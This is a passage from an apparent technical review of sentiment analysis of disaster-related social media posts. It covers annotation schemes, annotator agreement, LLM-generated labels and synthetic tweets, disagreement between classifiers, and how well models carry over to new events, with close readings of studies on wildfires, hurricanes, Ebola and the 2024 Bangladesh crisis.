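A team that wants sentiment readings from HumAID must therefore get sentiment labels elsewhere. Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models*, for a system that writes reports for the press and the emergency services. They fine-tuned several encoders on 16,000 tweets from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. They give the set's size, its two labels (positive and negative), and a link to a page called "us-news-dataset". BERT had the highest AUC (the AUROC measure described earlier). Because HumAID has no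 sentiment labels, the comparison most likely used tweets from the Kaggle set. A high score would then show that BERT can rank those tweets by sentiment, but they may be very different from posts about a wildfire.

The paper's system has no neutral label, so it has to label every disaster post positive or negative. One post announces that a stadium in Austin has opened to evacuees and urgently needs nappies and clothing. The system labels it positive, with the emotion "optimism" (which isn't among the eight emotions the paper lists). A relief manager who looked for need among the negative posts would miss this request. The system also labels a message of sympathy to victims of California's Camp Fire positive, and a notice about long queues for relief cards in Calgary negative.

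### Prayers, thanks, damage reports and sarcasm

Training on disaster posts would solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as negative. Mohammad (2016) argued in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* that people asked only to choose between positive, negative and neutral are unsure about many kinds of sentence and label them inconsistently. These include prayers, sarcasm, rhetorical questions, retweets and unemotional reports of terrible events, all common in a disaster.

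Mohammad proposed two questionnaires. The short one asks what kind of language the writer uses, with extra options for mockery and for a mixture of positive and negative, which would suit the Mill Road post. The long one asks separately about the writer's emotional state, the target of the opinion, the writer's attitude to the target, and how most people regard it. "Twelve homes destroyed on Mill Road" would get "unknown" for the writer's state and "negative" for the event, whereas most three-way schemes force an annotator to choose between those two answers. Crowd workers may find the long version's questions hard to tell apart, though.

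Some researchers define sentiment to fit a particular purpose. Dong and colleagues wanted to know how well governments and relief agencies were performing, so they counted a tweet as positive if it reported that these bodies were helping and as negative otherwise. The table applies their rule and three others to four invented posts, going by the wording of each.

| Post | Mohammad, short questionnaire | Ma and colleagues, human annotators | Ma and colleagues, LLM prompt | Dong and colleagues |
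|---|---|---|---|---|
| God be with everyone in Hartwell tonight | Positive | Positive | Positive, or neutral if in doubt | Negative |
| Thank you to the fire crew who got Mum out | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Twelve homes destroyed on Mill Road | Negative | Neutral | Negative | Negative |
| Great job with the pumps, council | Mockery | No rule stated | Neutral unless the sarcasm is plain | Negative |

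Only the thank-you gets the same label throughout. The prayer is perhaps the most troublesome for relief work. People pray for badly hit places, so a rule that counts prayers as positive could give the worst-hit town the most positive score.

The two middle columns come from the same wildfire study. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to label factual information neutral, but told the LLM that a tweet conveying harm or property damage was negative. An LLM that followed its prompt would therefore be marked wrong on factual reports of damage. The paper doesn't break down the errors by type of tweet, so it is unclear how much this lowered the LLM's results, but it is a reason not to assume that the LLM misunderstood every tweet on which it disagreed with the annotators.

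### How often people agree

People also disagree when they all have the same three labels to choose from. WS-DL's *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), a blog post from a university research group, compared six people and three tools on 100 tweets in March 2025. The tweets were about safety in Khayelitsha, a South African township, not about a disaster. Two of the tools, VADER and TextBlob, are lexicon classifiers, and the third is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on TweetEval. The table gives kappa among the six people (Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers) and between each tool and the people's majority vote.

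| | Three labels | Negative or not | Positive or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people among themselves | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| RoBERTa and the majority | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| VADER and the majority | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| TextBlob and the majority | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

With three labels, kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.20 to 0.58, so a tool's score depended heavily on whose labels it was compared with. RoBERTa had a kappa of 0.72 with one annotator and 0.37 with another. A team that had hired only the second annotator would have judged the model about half as good.

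The table doesn't show that RoBERTa labels tweets better than people do. It compares RoBERTa with a majority vote, which is easier to match than any one person because it evens out individual quirks. A fair comparison would score each person against the majority of the other five, but the post doesn't report that. WS-DL also concludes that negative sentiment is easier to identify than positive. The results for RoBERTa and the word-list tools fit that conclusion, but the six people agreed slightly more about what was positive than about what was negative.

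Larger studies suggest that such disagreement is normal. For *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets on other subjects, three annotators labelled every tweet for sentiment. Kappa was 0.485, and all three agreed on only 54 per cent of the tweets. A fourth annotator settled the disagreements, which were over whether a tweet was neutral or had some sentiment. The final labels don't show which tweets were contested. On sarcasm, the three agreed on 80 per cent of tweets, but kappa was only 0.526 because most tweets aren't sarcastic.

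Careful preparation appears to help annotators agree. *AraHopeCorpus* (2026), which labelled Arabic comments about crises as hopeful, not hopeful or neutral, ran a pilot and then rewrote its instructions, mainly on religious expressions and sarcasm. Its annotators met every week to compare decisions, and kappa reached 0.71. Annotators can agree even on sarcasm. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 for Yoruba, against 0.56 to 0.62 in older work on English. Factual labels can be difficult too. In *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025), annotators had a kappa of 0.81 when marking which places a disaster had affected but only 0.61 when marking what it had done.

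### Labels written by an LLM

Because human labeling is slow and expensive, many teams now have a large LLM label the posts and then train a smaller model on those labels. *CrisisKD* used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to label 21,937 sentences from COVID-19 tweets, which took about a week on one graphics card. The model labeled the sentiment toward each thing a sentence mentioned separately, so one tweet could be positive about nurses and negative about a vaccine. The researchers then trained smaller models to reproduce these labels.

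A small model that closely reproduces a large LLM's labels may also reproduce its mistakes. If the LLM always labels prayers positive, the small model will learn to do the same, and a comparison between the two will show perfect agreement. More labels from the LLM won't help because the error is the same every time, whereas human annotators' mistakes are at least partly random and tend to cancel out over many posts.

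Haralović and colleagues therefore also had people label 500 tweets. Training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly reduced its agreement with the teacher's sentiment labels, from 92.2 to 91.0 per cent, but raised its accuracy against the human labels by 6.5 percentage points.

Another way to check the LLM's labels is to have people review a sample. For *DisImpact*, an LLM labelled posts by type of disaster impact, and three people from different disciplines checked 150 posts for every combination of disaster and platform. All three reviewed 50 of each 150, to measure their agreement with each other before comparing them with the LLM. They agreed closely with each other and with the LLM. Sampling each combination separately is a good idea, because an overall average can hide poor labels on one platform. For sentiment, though, 150 posts may be too few. If 10 per cent are negative,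 the sample contains 15 negative posts, and each one the LLM misses lowers its measured sensitivity by almost seven percentage points.

### Synthetic posts

An LLM can write the posts as well as the labels. Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto (2026) tried this for six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021 in *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets*. Software extracted a location from each real tweet, and a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters assigned a damage level. A much smaller Gemma model then wrote a new tweet for each pair of location and damage level.

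A program accepted a new tweet if it contained the name of the location, resembled real tweets with the same damage level and wasn't too similar to tweets already in the set. Otherwise the small model received a note of what was wrong and tried again. After three rounds, 20 to 50 per cent of the tweets had passed, depending on the earthquake. The final sets ranged from 2,547 tweets for Fukushima to 58,495 for Ridgecrest in California.

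The researchers then ran the same ready-made models on the real and the synthetic tweets. Across the six earthquakes, the accuracy of damage labels ranged from 32 to 65 per cent on real tweets and from 29 to 57 per cent on synthetic ones. The paper concludes that synthetic tweets can stand in for real ones, but the results for individual earthquakes are less encouraging. Accuracy fell from 59 to 29 per cent for Iquique in Chile and from 65 to 37 per cent for Haiti, but rose from 51 to 57 per cent for Nepal. Iquique had the second-highest accuracy on real tweets and the lowest on synthetic ones, so an agency that used the synthetic tweets to predict where a model would be least accurate would have wrongly picked Iquique.

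Locations were easier to find in the synthetic tweets, where accuracy was 74 to 88 per cent, than in the real ones, where it was 33 to 76 per cent. This is probably because every accepted synthetic tweet had to contain the place name exactly as the label gave it, while real people write "our road" or misspell the name.

None of these tweets has a sentiment label, but the method would work in much the same way for sentiment. A developer could run controlled tests by generating the same complaint with and without sarcasm, or with the name of a rich and a poor district, and checking whether the label changes. The method could also supply examples of rare kinds of post. It can't show how often people write such posts, what share of a district's posts is negative, or whether a human reader would agree with the labels. No person labelled anything in the earthquake study, and the model that estimated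 damage in the final test was smaller than, and related to, the one that had set the correct answers. A high score in such a test may only mean that related models produce similar outputs.

### Rare labels and missing languages

A training set also teaches a classifier how common each label is. Suppose the wording of a post is twice as common in negative posts as in others. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the post is negative are this ratio multiplied by the odds for posts in general:

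odds that this post is negative = 2 × (negative share / share of all other posts)

Suppose a post's words are twice as likely to appear in negative posts as in other posts. If half the training posts were negative, the odds that this post is negative are 2 × (0.5 / 0.5), or 2 to 1. That is a probability of 0.67, so the classifier labels it negative. If only a fifth of the training posts were negative, the odds for the same post are 2 × (0.2 / 0.8), or 1 to 2. That is a probability of 0.33, so the classifier doesn't label it negative.

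Training sets differ widely in the balance of their labels. The Stanford researchers began with review sentences that were half positive and half negative. In *CrisisKD*, 52 per cent of the labels were neutral, 36 per cent negative and 12 per cent positive. Some teams balance the categories on purpose. Belcastro and colleagues, for example, took 1,200 tweets from each humanitarian category. Balancing helps a classifier recognise rare categories, but the classifier then tends to assign too many posts in a live feed to them.

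Rare categories can be hard to classify, but so can common ones. The humanitarian classifier in the hurricane study had 405 training tweets about missing or found people and detected only 21 per cent of such test tweets. But it did much better on injured or dead people (an F1 score of 0.86 from 2,148 training tweets) than on sympathy and support (0.64 from 5,504), probably because reports of deaths use a narrower vocabulary.

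The shortage is worse for single towns. In their wildfire study, Ma and colleagues had no negative examples for Chico. They filled such gaps by borrowing labelled tweets from cities with similar populations and fire risk, and gave the borrowed tweets less weight. In Tulare, this cut the negative share of the training tweets from 55 to 26 per cent. The published percentages fit 6 negative tweets out of 11 before the borrowing and 20 out of 77 after it, so 14 of the 20 negative tweets used for Tulare probably came from other cities.

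Language is a larger gap. HumAID contains only English tweets because the budget didn't cover other languages. For the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, the team could place 172,067 tweets in the affected area, and the language filter removed 88 per cent of them. The rest came from people who wrote in English about an earthquake in a Spanish-speaking country. For Italy and Greece the filter removed nothing, which suggests that the team had collected only English tweets. Haralović and colleagues, whose own method has not yet been tried in another language, describe labelled crisis data as even scarcer outside English.

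Readers can work this out for HumAID because Alam and colleagues published the collection dates, how they located tweets and how many remained after each filter. Documentation for a sentiment dataset should include the same information and the annotators' instructions, with examples of prayers, thanks, sarcasm and damage reports. It should also state how many people labelled each post, how often they agreed before anyone settled or discarded the difficult cases, and what share of posts has each label in each language. If an LLM wrote the labels, users also need the model's name, the full prompt and the results of a human check on posts from the kind of disaster they are dealing with.

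## How far do classifiers disagree about the same disaster?

The film-review classifier that found the 2017 hurricane tweets so negative had already given unusually negative results for an earlier crisis. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Social Media Sentiment in Disaster Scenarios*, ran this classifier, part of Stanford's CoreNLP language software, on tweets containing the word "ebola" from the first eight days of September 2014. They also ran SentiStrength and SentiWordNet, which both use lists of scored words, on the same tweets.

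The last column of the table gives the score used for the California wildfire maps, which leaves out neutral posts.

| Classifier | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Negative share | Score from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreNLP | 529,848 | 138,630 | 24,089 | 77% | −0.91 |
| SentiStrength | 247,643 | 377,418 | 67,506 | 36% | −0.57 |
| SentiWordNet | 51,243 | 601,989 | 39,335 | 7% | −0.13 |
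| Majority vote | 261,500 | 405,394 | 25,673 | 38% | −0.82 |

Each row of the table adds up to 692,567 tweets, but the paper's text gives the total as 567,015. The counts of tweets with coordinates also differ (14,325 in the table, 5,338 in the text). The shares here use the row totals.

An official using CoreNLP would have seen a public in distress, while one using SentiWordNet would have seen hardly any distress. The classifiers disagreed mainly over which tweets were neutral. CoreNLP labelled 20 per cent of the tweets neutral, SentiStrength 54 per cent and SentiWordNet 87 per cent, while none of them labelled more than 10 per cent positive. Much of the gap may therefore come down to whether a plain report about a deadly virus counts as negative, which human annotators also find hard to decide.

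The totals also imply a minimum number of mistakes. CoreNLP labelled 478,605 more tweets negative than SentiWordNet did, so the two must have disagreed on at least that many, or 69 per cent of the tweets. At least one label is wrong wherever they disagree, so at least one of the classifiers must have been wrong on at least half of these tweets, which is more than a third of the total.

The counts can't show which classifier was more accurate, because nobody had labelled the tweets by hand. Lu and colleagues suspected that SentiWordNet was biased towards positive labels, since it found nearly as many positive tweets as negative ones. But it classified a smaller share as positive than SentiStrength did, so it seems more likely that it missed both positive and negative sentiment.

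### Putting it to a vote

Lu and colleagues responded by letting the three classifiers vote. Each tweet got the label that most of them chose, along with a measure of doubt called vote entropy, which is zero when all the votes agree and grows as they spread out:

entropy = − sum over labels of (share of votes × log of that share)

Dividing the entropy by its highest possible value, which is ln 3 (1.099) for three labels, gives a score from 0 to 1. With three classifiers, only three scores are possible. A unanimous vote scores 0. A two-to-one split has an entropy of −(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3), or 0.637, so it scores 0.58. If each classifier chooses a different label, the score is 1.

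Lu and colleagues mapped each tweet as a blurred dot if its score was above a threshold, set at 0.6 in their illustration. A two-to-one split scores just below 0.6, so it gets the same sharp dot as a unanimous vote, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have blurred it. A three-way split needs one positive label, and the three classifiers gave only 130,930 positive labels between them, so at most 19 per cent of the tweets can have split three ways. Since the classifiers disagreed on at least 69 per cent, at least half of all the tweets were two-to-one splits, which would appear as certain on the map at a threshold of 0.6.

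The score also doesn't depend on which labels are in dispute. Two negative votes and one positive vote give 0.58, as do two neutral votes and one negative vote, though the first disagreement is much more serious.

The result of a majority vote depends on which classifiers are included. CoreNLP and SentiWordNet were usually at opposite extremes, so SentiStrength often had the deciding vote, and the majority's negative share (38 per cent) was close to SentiStrength's (36 per cent). If a classifier very similar to CoreNLP had replaced SentiWordNet, the majority's negative share would have been near 77 per cent. Lu and colleagues left the question of whether voting improved accuracy to future work.

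### A comparison with human labels

Human labels show which tools are wrong, and can also show that the tool with the most accurate total isn't the most accurate at labelling individual comments. *Public Health Discussions on Social Media* (Gandy, 2025) compared four tools on YouTube comments about the US opioid crisis, a slower emergency than a flood but with similarly grim posts. Of the 5,533 comments left after neutral and unclear ones were removed, human coders had labelled 88 per cent negative. ChatGPT 4.0 labelled 98 per cent negative, the word-counting program LIWC 82, a commercial spreadsheet tool called T2D 66 and VADER 56.

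LIWC came closest to the true share and VADER was furthest from it, but VADER was best at telling negative comments from positive ones. Its AUROC was 0.80, against 0.77 for T2D and 0.75 for LIWC. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how a tool ranks comments, while the share depends on the cut-off between negative and positive. VADER mostly ranked the comments in the right order, but its cut-off was wrong for such a negative collection. LIWC made more ranking errors, but they partly cancelled out in the total.

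An agency with a few hundred hand-labelled posts could move VADER's cut-off. It would have less to work with in ChatGPT's case, because calling nearly everything negative is close to a constant rule, and its agreement with the human coders was poor by Cohen's kappa. (VADER's, the best of the four, was only fair.)

### Seven models, two disasters

The fullest recent comparison on disaster posts is the October 2026 study by Ma and colleagues. It covers the January 2025 wildfires and Hurricane Helene, which struck Florida in September 2024. The Helene data consist of 40,880 posts from 29 Florida communities. The study compares three existing models (VADER, RoBERTa and the small Mistral LLM) with four that the researchers built. Two of the four use only the text of a post, and the other two also use data on how people were moving around. In each pair, one model serves all cities and the other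 is adjusted for each city.

The researchers trained the model first on Mistral's labels and then on human ones. In both stages, they kept the language encoder fixed and trained only the parts that combine and classify its output.

The movement data came from a supplier that used phones to record visits to shops and other places. The researchers turned these visits into daily counts of trips between small areas, dropped routes with fewer than five trips, and summed the rest by city. Because the phones aren't linked to posts, every post from Malibu on a given day has the same movement figures. Those figures can't explain why one resident is angry and another grateful. They can only make the model treat the same words differently depending on the city or day.

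To adjust a model for a city, Ma and colleagues borrowed labelled posts from similar cities. They described each city by its population, housing, income and exposure to the hazard, although they ranked cities by hazard risk alone in training. Each local post has a weight of 1. Each borrowed post gets the weight of its donor city, and the donor cities' weights add up to 1. With five equally similar donors and 100 labelled posts from each, every borrowed post would count for 0.2, and together they would count as much as 100 local posts. A city with only a dozen labelled posts of its own would then get a model shaped mostly by posts from other cities.

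| Model | California accuracy | California macro-F1 | Florida accuracy | Florida macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 19.54% | 0.2010 | 53.00% | 0.5238 |
| RoBERTa | 60.51% | 0.4444 | 75.00% | 0.7234 |
| Mistral | 67.92% | 0.5107 | 75.00% | 0.7363 |
| Text only, all cities | 71.43% | 0.2778 | 75.40% | 0.7298 |
| Text only, adjusted by city | 72.37% | 0.3967 | 74.80% | 0.7266 |
| Text and movement, all cities | 75.47% | 0.5549 | 76.80% | 0.7483 |
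| Text and movement, adjusted by city ("adaptive") | 77.22% | 0.5923 | 77.80% | 0.7615 |

The fourth model is the one whose California results match a rule that calls every post neutral. With 71.43 per cent of the test posts neutral, that rule's F1 for the neutral class is:

2 × 71.43 / (100 + 71.43) = 0.8333

The other two classes score zero, so the macro-F1 is 0.8333 / 3, or 0.2778. The adaptive model's 77.22 per cent is less than six points above that baseline.

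The published accuracies are consistent with test sets of 742 posts for California and 500 for Florida. That would mean the adaptive model classified 14 more Florida posts correctly than Mistral and RoBERTa did. The margin of error for an accuracy of 75 per cent on 500 posts is almost four points either way, so another sample could easily change the order of the last six models. The gaps are clearer in California, where 69 posts separate the adaptive model and Mistral. *Comparing BERTBase, DistilBERT and RoBERTa in Sentiment Analysis for Disaster Response* (Firmansyah, Afriansyah and Lorini, 2025) found RoBERTa the most accurate of the three encoders on multilingual disaster posts and DistilBERT the most efficient to run.

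In California, the adaptive model was the best overall, but Mistral was better at finding negative posts, with an F1 of 0.54 against 0.45 for RoBERTa and 0.44 for the adaptive model. The adaptive model's lead came from neutral posts (0.87, against Mistral's 0.78) and positive ones (0.47 against 0.22). A relief agency that tracks the share of negative posts might reasonably prefer Mistral. In Florida, the adaptive model led in all three classes, though by less than 0.01 for negative posts.

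### One city, three moods

These differences look modest until the labels become a map. For three places near the California fires, Ma and colleagues report these scores on the scale from −1 to +1:

| City | Mistral | Text only | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | −0.61 | −0.47 | +0.25 |
| Altadena | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.40 |
| Los Angeles | −0.33 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Mistral labelled about four posts in Pasadena negative for every one it labelled positive, while the adaptive model labelled five positive for every three negative. Most dashboards would therefore show the city in a different colour depending on which model they used.

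Ma and colleagues argue that the adaptive model picks up real local differences. In their February paper on the same fires, they suggest that Pasadena's positive score reflects a stronger emergency response and volunteer efforts, and they link Altadena's negative score to late evacuation orders. This may be right, but a score of −0.61 for Pasadena would have been just as easy to explain, since the city is next to the Eaton Fire. Nobody surveyed residents, so the scores can't be checked against an independent measure of the city's mood. The test set is also too small to settle the question, with 742 posts across 29 cities, or about 26 per city.

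The adaptive model's score of −1 for Los Angeles is a reason for caution. It means the model found no positive posts there, or so few that they disappear in rounding, whereas Mistral found one for every two negative posts. It seems unlikely that almost nobody in the city posted thanks to firefighters, so the model adjusted for Los Angeles may have stopped assigning the positive label.

It is also unclear which model produced the text-only scores. The October paper attributes them to the version adjusted by city, but the February paper attributes the same −0.47 for Pasadena to the version for all cities. That version labeled every test post neutral, and if it had labeled every Pasadena post neutral too, the score would be zero divided by zero.

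Ma and colleagues point to the spread of scores between Florida cities as a strength. The standard deviation was 7.2 percentage points for the adaptive model, 6.7 for the text-only model and 6.1 for Mistral. But random errors also widen the spread, so a higher standard deviation could reflect either real differences between cities that the other models missed or more noise.

### Movement, and the towns with few posts

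Ma and colleagues also compared each city's daily sentiment with how much people were moving. They report R², the share of the variation in one that a linear fit to the other explains. In Altadena, R² was 0.61 for the adaptive model and 0.55 for a text-only model. In Los Angeles, it was 0.19 and 0.12. When people moved more, posts were more positive in all four California cities they examined, but more negative in Tampa, Jacksonville and Ocala. In Daytona Beach there was almost no relationship.

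An agency therefore can't assume that falling movement is a sign of distress in every disaster. The higher R² doesn't show that the adaptive model is more accurate either. That model uses the movement data to choose its labels, so the labels are likely to follow movement more closely, and Ma and colleagues say that the match isn't independent validation. The source of the data is also unclear, because the February paper names Spectus as the supplier and the October paper names Veraset, yet their California accuracies are identical to four decimal places.

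The format of the movement data also affects the model's performance. In Florida, the all-cities model had a macro-F1 of 0.73 using the text alone. This fell to 0.70 when the researchers described movement in words and added it to the post, but rose to 0.75 when they entered the same information as separate numbers.

The study also aimed to help places that post little by using borrowed posts to make up for missing ones. In Merced, a non-urban city in California, borrowing raised the positive share of the training posts from 0 to 34 per cent and cut the negative share from 50 to 39. San Diego's shares changed by four points or less. Ma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Florida, with Tampa and Jacksonville stable and Palm Coast and Daytona Beach changing more. But in their figures, Jacksonville's negative share rose from 36 to 45 per cent, a bigger change than in Palm Coast or Daytona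 Beach.

These figures are shares of the training data. They show that the model for Merced learned from more positive posts, which other cities supplied, but not that it labels Merced's posts better. The researchers don't report accuracy separately for urban and non-urban places, which they would need to do to show that.

### The same LLM on another day

A prompted LLM can also rate the same text differently from one run to the next. In *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate one restaurant review 100 times on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. With a cut-off at 0.5, the review would count as negative in some runs and positive in others.

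This happens because an LLM calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word, and at a temperature of zero the LLM should nearly always pick the most likely one.

Changing the wording of a prompt can change a classifier's answer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also asked another LLM, Mixtral, to rate a set of reviews twice, once with a number and once with a label. Some reviews that it labelled negative had fairly high scores, and some that it labelled positive had low ones. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), replacing the word "Predict" with "Select" in a prompt lowered accuracy on four emotions from 44.5 to 41.1 per cent, and listing the emotions in another order lowered it to 40.9. That test used an old and small model, Llama 2, on speech, and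 current models may be steadier. Prompts also differ widely in how much they restrict the answer. The examples in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) include instructions that list the permitted labels and openings that the model has to complete, such as "My feedback to the film is".

The wording of the prompt affects a sentiment reading more than random variation between runs does. Suppose 10 of the 100 Hartwell posts are borderline and the LLM labels each one negative half the time. The negative share will typically vary by about 1.6 points from run to run. With 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them borderline, the variation shrinks to about 0.16 points because the random choices average out. But if someone changes the last rule of the prompt from "When unsure, choose neutral" to "When unsure, choose negative", all the borderline posts may move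 together, which can shift the reading by five points or more regardless of the number of posts.

Adding examples to the prompt, a common remedy, may not help much. *Evaluating robustness of LLMs on crisis related microblogs* tested GPT-4o and other models on humanitarian categories and found that examples brought minimal improvement. It also found that the models handled typos poorly, and typos are common when people post in a hurry.

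The model can also change while the prompt stays the same. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warned that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's models without notice and withdrew the fixed versions it sold to programmers after a fairly short time. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) raised the same problem with commercial models in general, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to record the model's version and the full prompt.

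There is some evidence that model updates do little harm. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) tested GPT-4 on 14 labelling tasks in April 2023 and again in November. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points and F1 by 0.022.

An update can change how many posts a classifier calls negative without changing its accuracy. The invented classifier from Hartwell labelled 79 of 100 posts correctly and called 23 negative. If an update makes it catch four more of the negative posts but also mislabel four more neutral ones as negative, it will still be right on 79 posts but will call 31 negative. If the update arrives overnight, the dashboard will show sentiment suddenly worsening on a day when nothing happened. An agency can catch this by running the classifier on the same set of old posts whenever the version changes. A model that the agency downloads and runs itself, such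 as Mistral, changes only when someone replaces it.

### What newer models might change

No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on the sentiment of disaster posts. Ma and colleagues compared eight LLMs on their own labelled posts before choosing Mistral, which came first with 75.4 per cent. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. Gemini 2.5 scored 65 per cent, and two versions of GPT-5 scored 60 and 55.

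These results don't establish that a small free model classifies disaster posts better than GPT-5. The accuracies of all five commercial models are multiples of five, which would be expected if each had labelled only 20 posts, since each post would then count for five percentage points. Mistral's accuracy fell to 67.9 per cent in the main test. The LLMs' prompt also conflicted with the annotators' instructions on reports of damage, which may have lowered the models' scores.

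The closest test of newer models, *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026), is on general emotion. In April 2026, it gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a choice of 13 emotions, with no examples in the prompt. Stronger models probably understand more of what people write in a disaster, but someone still has to decide whether a prayer counts as positive.

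### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement among classifiers is more reliable when they make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each judge correctly whether a post is negative for 80 per cent of posts. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 90 per cent of posts (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and all three are wrong on less than 1 per cent. If they all misread the same posts, such as sarcastic ones, the majority is right on only 80 per cent and all three are wrong on the other 20 per cent. Vote entropy is zero whenever all three agree, so the map would show these shared errors as certain.

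LLMs are closer to the second case than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had judged each pair. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters the nine were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

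In this formula, k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. For nine models, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs and the best single model on 71.8, whereas nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the formula's value cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

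The task wasn't sentiment analysis, but Kohli cites a 2024 study by Lefort and colleagues in which combining sentiment models brought only a marginal gain. The problem also seems unlikely to fade as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models, even those from different companies, shared more of their errors.

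Some classifiers also learn from other classifiers. The adaptive model in the wildfire study started with Mistral's labels, so any agreement between the two is partly a result of that shared starting point.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check on accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from LLMs on hard science problems. In one set of results, the model gave mostly the same answer on 77 per cent of the entries, and 48 per cent of those consistent answers were wrong. Labelling a post is much easier than graduate-level physics, so the error rate should be lower, but if a model always misreads a local expression, repeating the question won't reveal the mistake.

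Many teams save time by sending a human checker only the posts on which classifiers disagree, but this leaves shared errors uncorrected. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. Checkers who saw only the disputed pairs would have missed all 29, so an agency should also have people read a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.

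## Does a classifier tested on one disaster work in the next?

Testing a classifier on a hand-labelled sample measures its accuracy only on posts like those in the sample. Most published accuracy figures come from a random split, in which researchers collect posts from one event, shuffle them, train the classifier on perhaps 80 per cent and test it on the rest. The test posts therefore come from the same days as the training posts, and often mention the same streets or repeat the same phrases.

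This makes a classifier look more reliable than it is, because it can learn shortcuts that work only for that event. Suppose most of the Hartwell posts that mention Mill Road are complaints. The classifier may learn to treat "Mill Road" as a negative phrase, which raises its score on the shuffled test posts. The shortcut won't help in the next town, and a month later in Hartwell it may cause the classifier to label residents' thanks to the builders on Mill Road as complaints.

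Distribution shift is a difference between the posts a classifier learned from and the posts it has to label. The mix of labels and the vocabulary can change. In *MASH* (2025), a collection of hurricane posts, requests and advice dominate before a storm, reports of damage as it strikes, and recovery afterwards. The same words can also change meaning. For example, "The pumps are still running" is good news early in a flood but a complaint about the noise weeks later.

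*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that randomly splitting data into training and test sets consistently overestimates how well language software does on new text. *It's about Time* (2023) found the same for programs that detect rumours, by comparing random splits with splits by date. The gap was much larger on datasets with hundreds of posts than on those with thousands, which is a concern for disaster work, where labelled sets are often small. *Coping in Crisis* (2026), a study of how people coped with the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, used 500 labelled tweets and tested its classifier on 75 of them. Both the training and test sets included tweets from every phase of the event. With 75 tweets, an accuracy of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and that margin doesn't account for any change in accuracy when the classifier is used on another earthquake.

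A stricter test holds out from training the later phases of the event, a whole disaster of the same kind, a different kind of disaster, or another language. Even recent papers often skip these tests. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (October 2026) leaves them to future work. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained on pooled data from several disasters may learn correlations specific to those events, but does not test for this. Ma and colleagues write that sentiment classifiers degrade sharply in new places and new types of event, but one of the two benchmarks they cite, CrisisBench, has labels for relevance and humanitarian category rather than sentiment. There is little direct evidence on sentiment classifiers, and the best of it comes from data on an uprising.

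### Seven weeks in Bangladesh

In September 2026, Alim, Tamim and colleagues published *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, a study of 199,399 Bangla comments posted on Facebook and YouTube in July and August 2024. During those months, student protests in Bangladesh led to an internet blackout and the fall of the government, and an unrelated flood struck in late August. The researchers divided the roughly seven weeks into five phases. The negative shares below are calculated from their label counts.

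| Phase | Dates (2024) | Comments | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the escalation | 5–15 July | 6,727 | 48% |
| Crisis and blackout | 16 July–4 August | 33,684 | 39% |
| After the blackout | 5–10 August | 46,197 | 44% |
| After the revolution | 11–20 August | 69,536 | 49% |
| Flood | 21–31 August | 43,255 | 56% |

The labels are unusually good. Fourteen students labelled the comments in pairs. All were native speakers who had lived through the events, and they could see the post each comment replied to. The two students in a pair agreed on 78.4 per cent of comments, with a kappa of 0.73, and senior colleagues settled the rest. Two people then relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the earlier labels, and their labels matched the earlier ones 94.2 per cent of the time. The process took about eight months, which is too long for any agency to repeat it during a flood.

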